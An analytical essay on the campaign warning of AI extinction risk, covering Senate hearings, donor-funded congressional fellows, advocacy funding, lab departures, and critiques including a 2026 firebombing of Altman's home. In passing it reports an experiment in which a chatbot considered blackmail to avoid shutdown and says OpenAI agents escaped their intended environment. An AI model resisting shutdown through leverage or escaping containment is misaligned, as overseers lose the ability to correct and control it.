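In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. At least four of the 21 witnesses (Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell) had signed one of the 2023 letters. But those signatories were four of the six witnesses at the first two hearings, which dealt with general rules for AI. Later hearings covered narrower subjects, such as journalism and election deepfakes.

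At least eight of the 21 witnesses worked for technology companies. Leach also counts Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus as partly in the industry, which would raise the number to ten. The count therefore depends on whether one regards Bengio as an independent scientist.

The Senate also held nine closed-door "insight forums" in late 2023, which had 165 guests according to Fortune (2023). The guests included executives, researchers and venture capitalists. There is no good count of how many of them considered extinction a serious risk, and no good measure of how much any of them influenced senators' views.

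The best data on news coverage end in September 2019. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most mentioned scholars had 77 percent of all mentions in Britain and 70 percent in the United States. In the two countries together, 12 of the 300 scholars had 64 percent of the mentions but only 6 percent of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had no mentions.

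Interviews with journalists suggested that the same people keep getting quoted because reporters on deadline return to sources who have already given a good quote, and other reporters find those sources' names in the published articles. Scientific merit, at least as measured by citations, had no detectable effect on who got into the news, while ties to industry had a large effect.

The Reuters Institute's count covers AI in general and ends three years before ChatGPT's release. It also leaves out academics based in Canada, which should exclude Hinton and Bengio. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for the people who now warn about extinction, but the journalistic habits the institute describes would favor a few famous names on any subject.

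A small example is the October 2026 letter in which 400 scientists called for an international AI regulator and for companies to disclose AI security breaches. The headline of Nichols (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, names two of them, both Canadian, as is the outlet. The number of signatures on a letter is a poor measure of influence, because it counts Hinton and an unknown graduate student equally.

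The same names also recur among supporters of legislation. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) names five academics who supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models: Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Hendrycks and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Its list of supporters is selective, so it can't show what share of the bill's academic support came from famous people.

### Does the tenth scientist matter?

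Some advocates argue that the first eminent computer scientist to endorse a policy can transform its prospects, that the third helps, and that the tenth adds little. If they are right, campaigners should spend their time on something other than recruiting more professors.

How much additional warnings from eminent scientists should change an official's mind depends on how independent the scientists are. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is serious, and believes that an eminent scientist is four times as likely to give a warning if the danger is serious as if it isn't. One warning should then raise the official's estimate to about 17 percent. If two more scientists reach the same conclusion independently, the second warning should raise it to about 46 percent and the third to about 77 percent. The second and third warnings each change the estimate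 more than the first did, though a tenth would barely change it.

But eminent scientists read the same papers and talk to one another, and Hinton and Bengio have been colleagues for decades. If the second scientist only repeats the first one's reasons, the official's estimate should stay at 17 percent. An official who suspects this has good reason to give a long list of names little weight.

The argument also leaves out the scientists who disagree. The opponents of SB 1047 included LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Fei-Fei Li, another of the field's best-known researchers. If the official takes LeCun's skepticism as seriously as the first warning, the estimate goes back to 5 percent. A fourth or fifth scientist on one side may then be useful simply because the other side has three.

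No publicly known experiment has tested this on officials, but the second hearing offers a discouraging example. Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the call for a pause, testified together. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI development to a gold rush. The two eminent scientists may have helped convince him of the danger, but they did not convince him that stopping was possible, and eight more computer scientists probably would not have either. Someone who knew how to verify an international agreement might have had a better chance.

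More scientists can still help by reaching people the first few can't. Bengio can attend only so many meetings, and a Republican senator from Texas might prefer to hear from an engineer at a Texas university. The 2023 extinction statement also needed many signatories, because it was meant to show worried researchers how many others agreed with them.

### From donors to Senate offices

Few congressional offices can afford an AI specialist, and donors have paid for some of these specialists. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Their spending created a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

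The most prominent donor is Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. His foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. In 2022 the foundation helped start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them in policy work, and pays them while they work for a year or two in a government office or think tank. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts the foundation's first grant to Horizon at $2.9 million. Good Ventures, another organization run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. No reliable public total exists for funding across the whole field.

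*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes an October 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead work on AI legislation, and all three senators had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for staff in this way.

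Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics also feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict the companies immediately. That second worry doesn't fit Blumenthal very well, because he was proposing to require AI companies to get licenses. Licensing would have restricted them a good deal, although it can also protect companies large enough to get a license.

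Defenders of the program say it gives the government expertise it lacks. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for potential donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service. This record could support both a supporter's claim that Horizon trains committed public servants and a critic's claim that one donor's money has a lasting effect on who works in government.

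AI companies have helped pay for congressional staff too. According to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, five companies, including Microsoft and Google, supported an American Association for the Advancement of Science program that placed six researchers in Senate offices. The industry also has much more money for ordinary lobbying. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon the following year.

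A fellow in a Senate office can suggest witnesses, draft questions and explain to a senator what a bill would do. This gives fellows a real opportunity for influence. The reporting shows where they worked and who paid them, but not that any senator changed a position because of a fellow.

The donors' investments are harder to defend than the fellowships. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, as did Tallinn, who helped build Skype. People who profit if Anthropic does well have therefore paid for much of the research and advocacy about how governments should regulate it. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Tallinn did not respond. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

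### Three researchers for every advocate

Most of this money has gone to research. In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws, used public websites and LinkedIn to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

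The count is rough because it relied on job titles and quick judgments about what each organization does, and it excluded Britain, where there are many more researchers. The director also had an interest in the result, because his group was short of money. He left out his own staff of ten, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Still, the count would have to be very wrong for advocates to actually outnumber researchers.

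He argued that the balance was wrong because governance research helps mostly by making advocates more effective, so more research adds little when there are few advocates. Suppose one more researcher makes every advocate 1 percent more effective. With 56 advocates, that researcher adds about as much as half an advocate and would do more good by becoming an advocate instead. With 200 advocates, the researcher would add as much as two.

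The weak point is the assumption that research matters only through full-time advocates. *AI 2027* reached the vice president partly because its story was easy to read, but it was also based on months of forecasting, and officials who met its authors could ask hard questions and get answers. Research can also win over the next eminent scientist. On the other hand, the director thought that a typical congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is even roughly true, very few staffers will read a governance paper unless someone brings it to them.

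The Center for AI Policy closed later in 2025 when it ran out of money. In two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and congressional offices had accepted its changes to three draft bills. A former employee admitted that nobody really knew how much the center had achieved, and blamed part of its failure on hiring too quickly and on disagreements about direction that led two founding members to leave.

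The former employee also blamed funders, who by his estimate spent less than 3 percent of their AI safety money on advocacy. One reason is tax law, since Americans can't deduct donations to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't fund such groups at all. Funders also worried that a clumsy advocate could exhaust a staffer's patience or make AI a partisan issue. The center had tried to avoid partisanship by building relationships in both parties, and its defenders thought AI would become partisan whether or not anyone lobbied. If so, funders who stayed out to prevent polarization left the subject to people who cared less about preventing it.

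### The turn to mass audiences

For years, many people who warned about AI thought that public campaigning was a distraction, or even dangerous because publicity might start a race to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares abandoned that view in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. The next month Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer.

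Paying online creators has reached far more people than protests have. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make received 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them, or $1.2 million a year. That is about a tenth of what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023.

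Another program, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 percent of what they made in that time concerned AI's effects on society. They included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. One fellow, Janet Oganah, usually talks about AI and work. Her audience is about 70 percent women, with many viewers in Africa and the African diaspora, and Bengio would have trouble reaching most of it.

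Views are a poor measure of persuasion, however. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Competition for views can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid shutdown. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video then got 10 million views. An official who watched it and then looked up the experiment might trust later warnings less.

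Many of those who warn about AI also want a broader coalition. The Future of Life Institute organized a declaration about keeping humans in charge of AI and holding companies accountable, whose supporters included labor unions and a conservative think tank. Alex McCoy, who works on the left-wing side of the Humans First campaign, argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and will listen to whichever groups are organized. He thinks protests about jobs, children and data centers will attract crowds that protests about extinction can't. A 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, a marketing group concerned with AI safety, partly supports him, since existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI.

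Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees. He thinks the movement's main assets are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could lose both. He also points out that the demands that attract crowds may do little to reduce the risk of extinction. For instance, a ban on new data centers in one county might just move them to the next county.

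Popular campaigns are harder to control than research institutes. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the right response to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had written online about extinction from AI. PauseAI, a protest group whose chat server he had used, condemned the attack. Leicht's caution looks more reasonable after such events. Transformer argues nearly the opposite, that people who are already frightened and angry need a peaceful movement to join.

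### Whether to work inside the companies

Many of the people who warn about AI risk work, or used to work, for the companies they warn about. They usually join because they think someone will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better if careful people are involved. Employees can see the newest models, which outsiders can't, and may be able to fix problems in them before release.

In October 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He conceded that company staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that some of their work mainly made the next model easier to ship. He also thought the chief executives' behavior didn't match their warnings. He rejected the argument that each company has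 to build advanced AI before a less moral competitor does, because he thought none of them was ready to build it safely.

Bengio has an interest here as well. He is recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has a reason to want the companies' researchers, but he is also offering them jobs, which earlier critics of the companies often couldn't do.

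Eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explained their departures to New York Magazine that month. According to a Chinese account of the interviews by 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers deserting their companies?"), they had known about the risks all along, and some had joined because of them. They lost trust in the companies' leaders, who listened carefully, promised change and then did little. Some companies had also made departing staff choose between keeping shares they had already earned and being free to criticize. People who left in frustration will naturally describe trying to change a company from inside as hopeless, and eight interviews can't show how many colleagues have changed something by staying.

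Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that he was continuing his safety work at METR, the independent testing group. He argued that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's partly through luck. If he is right about competition, a safety researcher can win every internal argument over minor measures and still lose those over measures that would slow the company down.

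Staff who stay at AI companies can also warn publicly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon's warning when he resigned in September. A company that tolerates this gets some credit for openness, and the staff keep their access. But officials may reasonably wonder why people who believe such warnings continue to build the models.

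Some of those who warn about AI chose never to work at the companies building it. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that as these companies hire professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. Even researchers who join a company to make its models safer may leave legislators without independent experts to consult.

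People outside the companies can also become too close to them. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that people who warn about AI are trying to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Daniel Filan of METR, one of 17 AI safety experts surveyed about the field's mistakes, made a similar point. He said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

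The disagreement is mostly about how much one more careful employee changes what a company does. Researchers give up little influence by leaving if the company can easily replace them, and have some power to bargain before going if it can't replace them. Neither Bengio nor the people who stay can measure this effect from where they are, and it probably differs between someone who designs tests and someone who can stop a release.

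### The risks of relying on a few people

A movement that depends on a few people is vulnerable to losing any of them. Hinton is in his late seventies. Amodei, who began to support a slowdown only in 2026, could change his mind again. Opponents also have fewer people to discredit, which may be why they spend so much effort on the donors. David Sacks calls the whole network the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

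Dependence on a few donors may be worse because it is harder to see. When several funders with similar backgrounds turn down a group, it closes, and nobody finds out what it would have achieved. Critics can also raise the funders' links to Anthropic against dozens of otherwise separate organizations, and even a think tank that has never taken Anthropic's side will have to answer that objection. More small donors and government money would help, though a government that funds LawZero may find it awkward either to ignore Bengio's advice or to be seen following it.

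Relying on eminent people also means relying on their judgment about when to speak. Bengio writes that he long played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out. An official who took his advice before then would have concluded that the danger was remote and that somebody else would deal with it in time.

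## The arguments against believing the warnings, and the replies

Few officials have time to weigh the technical case for AI risk, so opponents of the warnings often focus on the people who make them. They ask what those people gain, who pays them, how accurate their past predictions were and what harm their message does.

### Self-interest

An AI company might exaggerate the danger of its own products to attract investors and customers, who may think that anything capable of ending civilization must also be very useful. Gizmodo calls AI executives' early warnings "as much a sales tactic" as an earnest prediction. A company might also exaggerate the danger to encourage safety rules that could keep out rivals. If a licensing law cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.1 percent of it, but a startup with $20 million would lose half.

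Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, develops the charge more fully by contrasting AI companies with cigarette makers, whose executives decided in December 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead point to possible future disasters, which makes current problems seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, but none of them paused. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months she was pushing to weaken the act.

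Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. The order of events fits his account, but it would also fit if a politician took the extinction statement seriously and later gave in to ordinary lobbying.

The usual reply is that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Hinton left Google mainly to criticize it freely, and some staff who left other companies risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls. He had no AI model to sell at the time, though he co-founded OpenAI later that year.

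Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that executives in dangerous industries usually play risks down, and that a company which frightens legislators may well end up with stricter rules. They also cite a 2024 complaint to the US financial regulator, in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. A company that profited from fear would have less reason to do that. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he has a stake in the question too.)

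The charge of self-interest also fits some companies better than others. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have backed super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. These committees accuse the "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. Meta and OpenAI evidently don't expect to gain much from such rules. Anthropic might, so an official has more reason to suspect self-interest when Anthropic asks for regulation than when a retired professor does.

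Suspicion of a speaker's motives is a reason to ignore a warning, but not to believe the opposite. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is serious, and believes an executive would warn about it either way. The warning should leave the official's estimate at 5 percent, not lower it to 1 percent.

### A funded ideology

David Sacks has blamed what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. The phrase suggests a network in which donors pay for alarming research and the alarm brings in more donations.

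Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, describes close ties among some of the people in this network. Holden Karnofsky, who helped direct Open Philanthropy's grants, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million for AI governance work to the RAND Corporation, a think tank led by Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

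Landau-Taylor also compares the people warning about AI with earlier movements that expected the world to be transformed. The apostles said that nobody could know when Christ would return, but many early Christians expected it in their own lifetimes. Marx held only that communism would inevitably come someday, while his followers expected to see it. Landau-Taylor finds the same split between Yudkowsky, who has spoken against "AI timelines", and the many followers who debate them. He concedes that such patterns don't directly bear on whether a particular prophecy is true.

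Funding can distort what officials hear even if nobody lies or changes their mind. Suppose 100 researchers study the danger, and 30 conclude that it is serious. If donors then fund 25 of those 30 and only five of the other 70, five out of six funded researchers will be worried. An official who meets only funded researchers will overestimate how much of the field is worried.

The remedy is to ask people who don't depend on the donors. In AI Impacts' survey of researchers, the median estimate was 5 percent. That is far below the estimates of the best-known warners, which gives the charge some support, but it is far too high for anyone to call the worry an invention of a few foundations.

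Sacks's claim about consumers is weaker. Americans worry most about privacy, children and jobs, and existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's poll. If donors had turned the public against AI by paying for talk of extinction, extinction would probably rank higher.

Sacks has also recently launched an AI super PAC, so both camps have money behind them. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to the two camps have polarized the field. She thinks policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or push back against, when they need to pay more attention to AI's effects on civil rights.

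### Failed predictions

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after heavy advertising. Altman had said it felt "like a PhD-level expert" and made him feel useless by comparison. GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but it had embarrassing bugs, and many people thought it was a step backward in everyday use. OpenAI also cut off access to its older models without warning, then quickly restored it.

Two of the Trump administration's main voices on AI took the disappointment as a verdict on the warnings. Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". (The boasts that GPT-5 failed to live up to were Altman's, not Yudkowsky's.)

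The 20 people interviewed soon afterward for MIT Technology Review were mostly unmoved, according to Obsolete. They considered GPT-5 more distracting than informative, and talk of an investment bubble a minor setback. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a research nonprofit, was relieved: "Thank God we have more time." Kokotajlo called Sacks's and Krishnan's statements "deranged and/or dishonest". Several interviewees feared that Washington would overreact to a short-term disappointment and undo their progress on policy, such as California's new AI safety law and the first steps in applying the EU's AI Act.

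Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought a few months' delay mattered much less than how expert forecasts had changed over the previous several years. Experts had once expected AGI to take many decades, and most now expected it to take between a few years and 20. She said a lot of people should be working on the problem even if AGI were 30 years away.

These people had spent years on the cause and were unlikely to abandon it over one product, so their confidence is weak evidence that they were right. Events since then are better evidence. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and earlier that year OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment. Fifteen months after GPT-5's release, its poor reception looks like a bad guide to the pace of progress. A writer at The Argument reviewed AI predictions for 2025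 and found that those based on feeling had done badly. One common mistake was to dislike AI and conclude that it would have little economic effect.

But the people with the shortest timelines haven't been vindicated either. Anyone who said AGI would arrive in 2025 was wrong, and in the spring of 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did not expect it until around 2050.

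A missed date may be only weak evidence against a forecaster who expects AGI soon. Suppose an official is undecided between two forecasters. One thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, and the other spreads the chance evenly over the next 50. If two years pass without AGI, the official's confidence in the first should fall from 50 to about 45 percent, because the first had given that outcome an 80 percent chance and the second 96 percent. Even a long run of missed dates would not be evidence about what AGI would do once it existed, because both forecasters could be equally worried about that.

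If missed dates never count against the danger, as this defense implies, it is hard to see what would. Barnett and colleagues, who work on AI themselves, make this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a book with such a confident title ought to be full of evidence. The problem is partly unavoidable, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Anyone looking back will therefore find that every such prediction whose date has passed has failed, even if the risk was high all along.

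People who warn of catastrophe can still make predictions that others can check before one happens. They argued for years that AI systems would tend to resist shutdown, so the Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down counts somewhat in their favor, although the situation was artificial. If much more capable systems kept accepting correction in realistic tests, that should count against the warnings.

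Landau-Taylor objects to AGI forecasts for a different reason: he thinks nobody has a sound method for predicting when a technological breakthrough will happen. Giving a range of probabilities doesn't help, in his view, because forecasters still need some basis for the numbers. He may well be right, but the objection applies equally to his own view that there is no reason to expect superintelligence soon. An official who accepted that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive would have to plan for an early arrival as well as a late one.

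### Distraction from present harms

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many AI ethics critics agree. A committee of Britain's House of Lords agreed more cautiously. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

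Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

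The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. The first two rows use a five-point scale and the others a ten-point scale.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (significant) | – | +0.25 (significant) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (significant) | – | +0.12 |
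| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and, because three or four would pass the usual test for statistical significance by chance, applied a stricter one, which the table uses. The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. In the first study they also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

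The −0.42 is the only result in the table that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the stricter threshold. The third study, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. A rough average of the two results, weighted by the number of participants, is a fall of about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. Participants in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they read.

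This is good evidence that people can hold more than one worry at a time. But reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about extinction for years, and the critics' main concern was always with institutions. A committee with ten hearings a year has to choose its subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether existential risk displaces other subjects in public agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

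Swoboda and colleagues look for signs that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms, and find few. They divide the argument into four claims: that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

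Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than fear does. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks. President Biden's order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples make it hard to believe that warnings of extinction have crowded out every other concern, but legislators might have passed more laws on bias, for example, if nobody had mentioned extinction.

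Swoboda and colleagues concede that some tradeoffs are real. Removing biased text from a model's training data, for instance, may do nothing to keep people in control of the model, but audits and incident reports help with both bias and control.

### Speeding up the race

Landau-Taylor's main charge is that the people warning about superintelligence helped create what they fear. To persuade others that superintelligence is dangerous, they first had to persuade them that someone could build it and that it would be enormously powerful, and some listeners cared more about the power than the danger.

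His evidence is mostly about who met whom. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. Tallinn was another important early investor in DeepMind. In 2015 Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter about AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and within months both had helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. In 2021 several of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, citing safety concerns. From 2015 to 2022 the effective altruism movement invited heads of AI labs to recruit at its conferences.

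Landau-Taylor says he raised the problem in 2013 with two leaders of the community around Yudkowsky, including the head of MIRI. Both accepted that their campaign might speed up AI development, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. He thinks their only mistake was imagining a race against foreign governments rather than among American companies.

Some leading warners have since said they regret their part in launching these companies, so the charge is at least partly fair. Their effect is much harder to estimate. Google was already investing heavily in neural networks, and its researchers published the design behind ChatGPT in 2017. If OpenAI had never existed, other companies might have reached the same point one or two years later, or perhaps ten. Landau-Taylor describes the connections but doesn't estimate how long the delay would have been.

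He also predicts that governments will repeat the pattern. If the warners convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he expects the government to develop it for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a century. The same researchers would then do much the same work for the government. The Trump administration has mostly rejected the warnings, so its actions aren't a fair test of this prediction. An administration that militarized AI without believing the warnings would be acting for other reasons, such as competition with China.

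Landau-Taylor also thinks slowing down wouldn't help, because American institutions are in decline and a later government would probably handle AI worse. But many people who want a delay want it mainly for technical research. Discoveries about how to control AI accumulate even when governments get worse, so a delay could still help if researchers make progress and if it slows work on more powerful systems more than work on safety.

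### Violence

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, setting fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to the Associated Press article *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

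The man pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). He had spent time on PauseAI's public chat server. KRDO reports that he had also talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

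Krishnan wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that spreading such ideas does "have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the firebombing suspect's posts and concluded that "AI existential risk" rhetoric had shaped a long process of radicalization. NonZero Newsletter quotes all three.

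Their argument requires only some listeners to be dangerous. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill every child on Earth may think violence is justified, and a message that reaches tens of millions of people will reach some who are unstable. Campaigners who want a mass audience therefore have to accept some responsibility for how they speak to it.

The main organizations condemned the attack at once. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect had posted 34 messages in about two years, that none explicitly called for violence, and that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI argues that frightened people will look for something to do, and without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Agustín Covarrubias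 of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought blaming the AI safety community was wrong but said that preventing radicalization "needs to be an active, ongoing effort".

Soares rejected the idea that talk of extinction amounts to incitement, writing that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". An attack on one executive wouldn't stop that company or its rivals, and would make the laws and treaties he wants harder to get. The blogger thezvi points out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that some opponents treat anyone who supports violence as a menace and anyone who condemns it as a fraud who can't really believe that everyone will die, so nothing the warners could say about violence would satisfy them.

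thezvi still wants some of them to change how they talk. He would drop words such as "murderer" and "evil", and any suggestion that the companies brought violence on themselves. He would keep plain statements of cause and effect, including the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. This seems a sensible line, though a disturbed reader could draw the same conclusion from either kind of sentence.

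Nobody has established what role the warnings played. The suspect may have become violent because of what he read, or sought it out because he was already ill. People have also threatened violence over AI for different reasons. Days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis council member who had backed a data center and left a note reading "No data centers". A group at Princeton University counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers.

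If frightening talk about AI is to blame, the companies share the blame, and a rule against alarming the public would restrict many executives as well as protesters. Altman called for people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" in a post that also described fear of AI as justified. Fortune (2026) notes that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months.

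### Truth and motive

The charges of self-interest and ideology concern the motives of the people giving the warnings. If opponents proved both charges, officials would have to stop trusting certain witnesses, but they would learn nothing about whether anyone can control a superintelligent system. Failed predictions do bear on whether the warnings are true, though mostly on their timing.

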